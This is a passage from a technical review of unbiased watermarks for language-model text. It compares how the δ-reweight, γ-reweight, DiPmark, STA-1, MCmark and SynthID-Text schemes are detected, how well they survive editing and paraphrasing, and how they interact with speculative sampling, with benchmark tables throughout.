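| Temperature 1.5 | 0.036 | 0.166 |
| A different BART summariser | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| No input article | 0.011 | 0.024 |

δ-reweight starts out four times stronger but falls well below γ-reweight as soon as the temperature is wrong. The way it picks tokens explains this. Suppose E is 0.78, so the generator picks b, which covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8. If the detector estimates P as 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, then b covers only 0.45 to 0.75, and 0.78 falls on c. The detector concludes that b was impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, small errors accumulate along the whole interval.

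Under γ-reweight, the shuffled order depends only on the code. A small error in P changes the ratio only for tokens near the midpoint, and tokens further to the right still count as doubled. γ-reweight therefore keeps 60% of its score at temperature 0.5, compared with 6% for δ-reweight.

Neither rule works well when an input is missing. At the rates in the last row, δ-reweight would need about 860 tokens and γ-reweight about 380, both much longer than a news summary. These estimates may be too low, because every score is 0 at d = 1, so the best of the 11 totals can never be negative, and unmarked text can also total slightly above zero, as the OPT answer did.

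### The case against needing the model

A provider has its own model but usually lacks the prompt behind a suspicious essay or article, and outsiders normally have neither. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, which four of the original six researchers co-wrote, lists needing both as a drawback of the earlier detector and warns that detection takes a lot of computation. In their benchmark UWBench, Wu and colleagues also describe the detector as not model-agnostic.

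Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *A Watermark for Low-Entropy and Unbiased Generation in Large Language Models*, add that changing only the first token of a text can greatly alter the text's computed likelihood. The watermark code depends on only five earlier tokens, but the model computes P from all the preceding text, so an early edit can change P through the end of the text.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues discuss how much compute detection needs and what to do when the prompt is missing. Detection takes a single forward pass, in which the model processes the finished text once and returns P for every position. This takes much less compute than generating the text, so it seems manageable for a provider that already runs the model. For a missing prompt, they suggest using an empty one or, for a translation, translating the output back into the source language. Using an empty prompt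 is a weak solution, given how little signal remained without the input, and they report no test of translating back.

Other researchers have looked for ways around this problem. *OpenStamp* (2026), a watermark for open-source models, also relies on a log-likelihood ratio but works without the prompt. It consistently favours certain tokens, which probably makes the ratio less sensitive to the exact context. The detector still needs the model's weights, and its score is not a formal statistical test, so it lacks a guarantee like Theorem 8. Ma's *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) describes another option, by Huang and colleagues, in which a smaller surrogate model supplies the probabilities.

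A detector with only the key can also test for γ-reweight by counting how many tokens come from the later part of each shuffled order. DiPmark introduced this count, and Mao and colleagues applied it to γ-reweight because the original paper had no comparable test. Their accuracy figures for γ-reweight therefore apply to this count, not to the maximin score.

### Detection with only the key and the text

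Hu and colleagues offer a model-agnostic detector for a version of δ-reweight that picks tokens by Aaronson's Gumbel-max sampling instead of the interval. The generator converts each token's random number R to G = −log(−log R) and picks the token with the largest G + log P.

Winning tokens tend to have large values of G, and the detector can recompute G without knowing P. The score is

s = log 2 − exp(−G).

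On unmarked text, exp(−G) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the expected value of exp(s) is exactly 1. The threshold is again −log α, with no correction for trying several values of d. The proof requires independent scores, so the detector gives a token a score of 0 if its context has already occurred in the text.

On watermarked text, the average score is log 2 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that is 0.69 − 0.38 = 0.31, less than a third of the LLR average. The average is negative whenever one token has a probability above about 0.83. A token with probability 1 is no evidence either way, and the LLR score would give it 0, but this score gives it −0.31 on average.

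In the summarisation test, this score averaged 0.078 per token, compared with 0.876 for the maximin score. A summary would need about 89 tokens to reach the threshold of 6.91. In translation, the maximin score averaged 0.429, but this score averaged −0.104, so longer texts only move further from the threshold. Hu and colleagues conclude that this score cannot detect the watermark in translations.

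That conclusion depends on their threshold. Unmarked text averages log 2 − 1, or −0.31, per token, so the watermarked translations still scored about 0.2 higher per token. A detector could use that gap by comparing a text's total score with the actual distribution of totals for unmarked text. By a rough normal approximation, a typical translation would cross a 0.1% threshold after about 230 tokens, which rules out detection in single sentences but not in longer documents.

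Later work on the Gumbel scheme follows this approach. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to rely on the chosen token's random number. When the vocabulary is large, that number ranks tokens nearly the same way as the likelihood ratio computed with whichever P most favours the watermark hypothesis.

In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Lattimore (2026) improves the detection score. Aaronson's original test adds up log(1/(1 − R)) for the chosen tokens, and his proof guarantees detection after a number of tokens that grows with the inverse square of the average entropy. Lattimore replaces the logarithm with 1/√(1 − R), capped at a maximum, which gives more weight to the rare values of R very close to 1. If the model always chooses between two tokens, and the less likely one has a small probability β, the guaranteed detection length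 grows roughly with 1/β, whereas under the older guarantee it grows nearly as fast as 1/β². Lattimore proves that the new test is close to the best possible for any model-agnostic scheme, assuming that the next-token distributions are independent draws from a single source.

Ma instead builds a likelihood ratio without knowing P, by averaging over many assumptions about how concentrated P might be. On text from two open models, this ratio separated marked from unmarked passages better than a version that spread the leftover probability evenly over all the other tokens, in all eight comparisons where there was room to improve. But the best existing score generally did better than Ma's ratio.

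These tests work only on text generated with the Gumbel version. A provider that marked its text with the interval version of δ-reweight can't use them on that text later, because the two versions use different codes.

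## How much editing does the watermark survive, and what have later schemes improved?

δ-reweight and γ-reweight survive light editing. γ-reweight does not survive paraphrasing, and no published test covers δ-reweight under paraphrasing. Later unbiased schemes are much easier to detect in unedited text, and one of them also holds up well under scattered replacements, but nearly all of them still fail under paraphrasing.

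### One edit spoils six scores

With five-token contexts, each token's score depends on that token and the five before it, so replacing one token spoils six scores. If someone replaces a share ε of the tokens at random, a score stays intact with probability (1 − ε)⁶, which is 53% at ε = 0.1, 26% at ε = 0.2 and under 2% at ε = 0.5.

Shortening the context from five tokens to two would limit the damage, leaving 73% of scores intact at ε = 0.1. But short contexts recur more often, so the generator would have to leave more tokens unmarked to keep its guarantee. Hu and colleagues mention error-correcting context codes as another possible remedy, but leave them to later work.

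Hu and colleagues tested editing on continuations of 512 prompts, each 16 tokens long. They replaced some of the tokens with random ones, computed the maximin score, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens replaced | δ-reweight | γ-reweight | Green list, boost of 1 | Green list, boost of 2 |
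|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9997 | 0.994 | 0.845 | 0.971 |
| 10% | 0.957 | 0.930 | 0.787 | 0.924 |
| 20% | 0.888 | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.868 |
| 30% | 0.815 | 0.757 | 0.674 | 0.796 |
| 50% | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.586 | 0.656 |

δ-reweight stays ahead of the stronger green list throughout, while γ-reweight falls behind it from 20% onwards. The comparison favours the unbiased rules, because their detector used the model's probabilities and the green-list detector only counted green tokens.

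Deleting tokens did slightly less harm than replacing them. With half the tokens deleted, the AUC was 0.703 for δ-reweight and 0.658 for γ-reweight. Deleting a token disrupts the contexts after it, as replacing one does, but it doesn't add noise by putting a random token in the text.

These results are weak evidence about practical detection. Sixteen tokens is a very short text, and a longer one would keep more intact scores. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee many detections at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, and a provider would want a rate that low before accusing anyone. Hu and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, which they considered beyond the scope of a paper about unbiasedness.

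### DiPmark: detection by counting

DiPmark, the scheme in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, generalises γ-reweight and adds a model-agnostic detector. It removes the first α of the shuffled interval, leaves the middle unchanged and doubles the last α.

In the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. With the order b, a, c and α = 0.2, Q is 0.5 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c. At α = 0.5 the middle stretch disappears and the scheme becomes γ-reweight, which gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4. A smaller α moves less probability and usually weakens the signal.

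The detector recreates the shuffled token list from the key and the context, then labels its second half green. It divides the list by number of tokens, not by probability, so it needs neither the model nor the prompt. About half the tokens in unmarked text are green, but watermarked text has more because the rule moves probability towards the end of the list. For a 200-token text, a threshold of about 122 green tokens keeps the false positive rate below 1%.

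The paper derives this threshold from an exact bound instead of the normal approximation that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the normal approximation wrongly flagged 12 of 500 unmarked texts, and the bound flagged 4. Checking 1,000 texts by counting took 90 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the detector of Hu and colleagues.

The drawback is that a count ignores how evenly the model's probability is spread across tokens. Suppose P gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b. With γ-reweight, the chosen token is always green when a comes last, but only 20% of the time when b does. On average it is green 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The detector gives this token the same weight as one from an evenly spread distribution, where nearly every choice would be green.

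The paper also proves that changing one token can lower the green count by at most *a* + 1, where *a* is the number of tokens in the context. Suppose 70% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text are green. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still flags the text after any changes to about 6% of its tokens if the context is one token long, but only about 2.3% if it is five. Random edits do less harm than this worst case, because about half the tokens they affect are green anyway.

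In the paper's own test, on texts of about 260 tokens, DiPmark's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.806 when 30% of the tokens were replaced. The paper lists lower figures for Hu and colleagues, but these are identical to the γ-reweight figures from the 16-token test above, so the comparison is not fair.

### STA-1: a second draw

In *Watermarking Large Language Models*, Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe STA-1, an unbiased way to use an ordinary green list. The generator draws a token from P and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the generator draws from P once more and keeps the second token, whatever its colour.

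For the same pair, STA-1 gives a probability 0.99 when it is green and 0.81 when it is red, which averages to 0.9. Under γ-reweight, its probability is 1 or 0.8. STA-1 therefore varies slightly less from key to key, and Mao and colleagues prove that this holds whenever one token dominates and the others share the remaining probability equally. They argue that this matters for code, where an unlucky key can push the model towards a wrong token. They generated ten programs per problem, each with a different key. Among the problems solved at least once, an average of more than 3.1 of the ten programs were correct with STA-1, compared with fewer than 2.9 with the other unbiased schemes.

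Watermarks in code were hard to detect even without edits. STA-1 and γ-reweight had AUCs of 0.677 and 0.671 on code, compared with 0.961 for both on news-like text.

### MCmark: more than two parts

*Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCmark, which can more than double a token's probability. MCmark splits the vocabulary into l equal parts, and the watermark code picks one. The generator multiplies the picked part's probability by l, up to a maximum of 1. Any remaining probability goes to parts that originally had more than 1/l. The detector counts how many tokens fall in the part picked for them, as about 1 in l tokens of unmarked text do.

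The paper illustrates the rule with two parts, red with probability 0.3 and green with 0.7. If the code picks red, red rises to 0.6 and green falls to 0.4. If it picks green, green rises to 1 and red falls to 0. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.7, but the token falls in the picked part 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Two-part MCmark is no better than γ-reweight on average. Both raise the probability of a green half from 0.3 to 0.6, or from 0.7 to 1. Chen and colleagues say that two-part MCmark is easier to detect than DiPmark, but their formula gives the same average for both at α = 0.5.

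The improvement comes from using more parts. If P is spread evenly over 20 parts, every watermarked token falls in its picked part, compared with 5% of unmarked tokens. Each watermarked token then adds log 20, or 3.00, to the LLR score, compared with at most 0.69 under γ-reweight. Using too many parts weakens the signal, because most of them then have almost no probability to multiply. Chen and colleagues tried from 2 to 32,000 parts and used 20 in their main tests.

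At a 0.1% false positive rate, MCmark detected 98.4% of unedited texts from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, compared with 81.8% for γ-reweight and 71.6% for STA-1. MCmark, which is unbiased, nearly matched the 98.8% detected by a biased green-list watermark with a boost of 2. With 10% of the tokens randomly replaced, MCmark detected 96.1% of texts and γ-reweight 59.4%. With 20% replaced, they detected 88.8% and 31.1%.

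### Edited and paraphrased text in UWBench

UWBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares these schemes on three small models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The texts are about 500 tokens long, and most schemes use two-token contexts. The table gives the share of texts detected at a 1% false positive rate. DIPPER, a neural paraphrasing model, produced the paraphrases.

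| Scheme | Unbiased | Unedited | 10% replaced | 30% replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-reweight | Yes | 75.9% | 27.0% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| STA-1 | Yes | 73.8% | 21.6% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| SynthID-Text | Yes | 97.3% | 26.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| MCmark, 10 parts | Yes | 97.1% | 96.1% | 39.3% | 5.1% |
| MCmark, 20 parts | Yes | 95.5% | 86.3% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Green list, boost of 2 | No | 96.6% | 91.7% | 62.1% | 1.4% |
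| Unigram, boost of 2 | No | 97.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 58.9% |

After paraphrasing, the detector flags γ-reweight text no more often than its allowed false positive rate. SynthID-Text is far easier to detect than γ-reweight before editing, but no easier after 10% of the text is replaced. MCmark with 10 parts does better than the green-list watermark when 10% of the text is replaced, but worse when 30% is.

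Only Unigram, a biased scheme from 2023, often survives paraphrasing. It uses the same green list for every token, so editing one token doesn't change the scores of its neighbours. An unbiased scheme can't simply copy this, because it needs an independent code for each token. Unigram also reduces quality. At a boost of 2, it raised the perplexity of news summaries from 6.39 to 8.28.

Unigram's detection rate is slightly higher after 10% replacement than before, which suggests that the edited and unedited results come from different sets of texts. Wu and colleagues also found that p-values varied about four times as much under paraphrasing as under 30% replacement. They left out translation because it changes almost every token, and they expect no unbiased watermark to survive it.

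UWBench almost certainly tested γ-reweight with DiPmark's count of green tokens, not the maximin score. Its setup doesn't name the detector, but its analysis groups γ-reweight with schemes that count green tokens, and its final ranking lists DiPmark at α = 0.5 in place of γ-reweight. A provider with the model and the prompt could probably detect more of the unedited texts. UWBench didn't test δ-reweight.

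UWBench's figures are lower than those in the MCmark paper, even at the same 0.1% false positive rate:

| Scheme and text | MCmark paper | UWBench |
|---|---|---|
| MCmark, 20 parts, unedited | 98.4% | 92.1% |
| MCmark, 20 parts, 10% replaced | 96.1% | 70.9% |
| γ-reweight, unedited | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| γ-reweight, 10% replaced | 59.4% | 13.6% |

Neither paper explains the gap. The MCmark figures come from one model and one dataset, while UWBench averages its unedited results over three other models and several datasets. Some of those datasets probably leave the model less choice, which would weaken every scheme. MCmark performs much better than γ-reweight in both papers, but three of its four authors also worked on UWBench, so the comparison lacks an independent check.

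### Stacking several watermarks

Another way to strengthen the signal is to apply an unbiased rule several times with separate keys, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*. Each layer reweights the previous layer's output and preserves it on average, so the whole stack is still unbiased. If the layers' scores were independent and equally strong, n layers would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, so four layers would double it.

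In practice, each watermark layer reduces the entropy available to the next. δ-reweight can't benefit from stacking because its first layer puts all the probability on one token. γ-reweight leaves some choice after each layer, but less each time.

Weakening each layer can therefore make the overall watermark easier to detect, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *More Haste, Less Speed*. They mix 80% of each layer's usual output with 20% of its input. For SynthID-Text with 30 layers, this raised detection from 75.1% to 79.7% on 150-token texts from Llama 3.2 3B, at a 0.1% false positive rate. Detection was only 52.8% with five layers of DiPmark at α = 0.5, which amounts to stacked γ-reweight.

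### Speed and deployment

Providers also have to consider how a watermark affects speed. Many of them speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The output still follows the large model's distribution, and the method saves more time when the large model accepts more of the proposed tokens.

A watermark can disrupt this agreement. If both models assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, the large model accepts every proposal when there is no watermark. If the provider applies δ-reweight only to the large model, the draft model proposes the required token 38% of the time. Using the same watermark code for both models solves the problem in this example because their distributions match, but in general the two distributions differ.

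Two of the original six researchers, Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang (2024), study this conflict in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*. Their framework reweights both models with a shared code. They prove that with more than two tokens in the vocabulary, no rule can always keep both the full watermark strength and the original acceptance rate. They offer one method that keeps the strength and another that keeps the speed.

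SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic both use, is the unbiased scheme that providers are known to have deployed. UWBench's results for it are therefore more relevant to deployed systems than those for γ-reweight, although the companies' settings, detectors and much larger models may give different rates. The key must stay secret. Mao and colleagues warn that if the watermarking mechanism leaks, people could evade detection or make text appear to come from a model that didn't write it.
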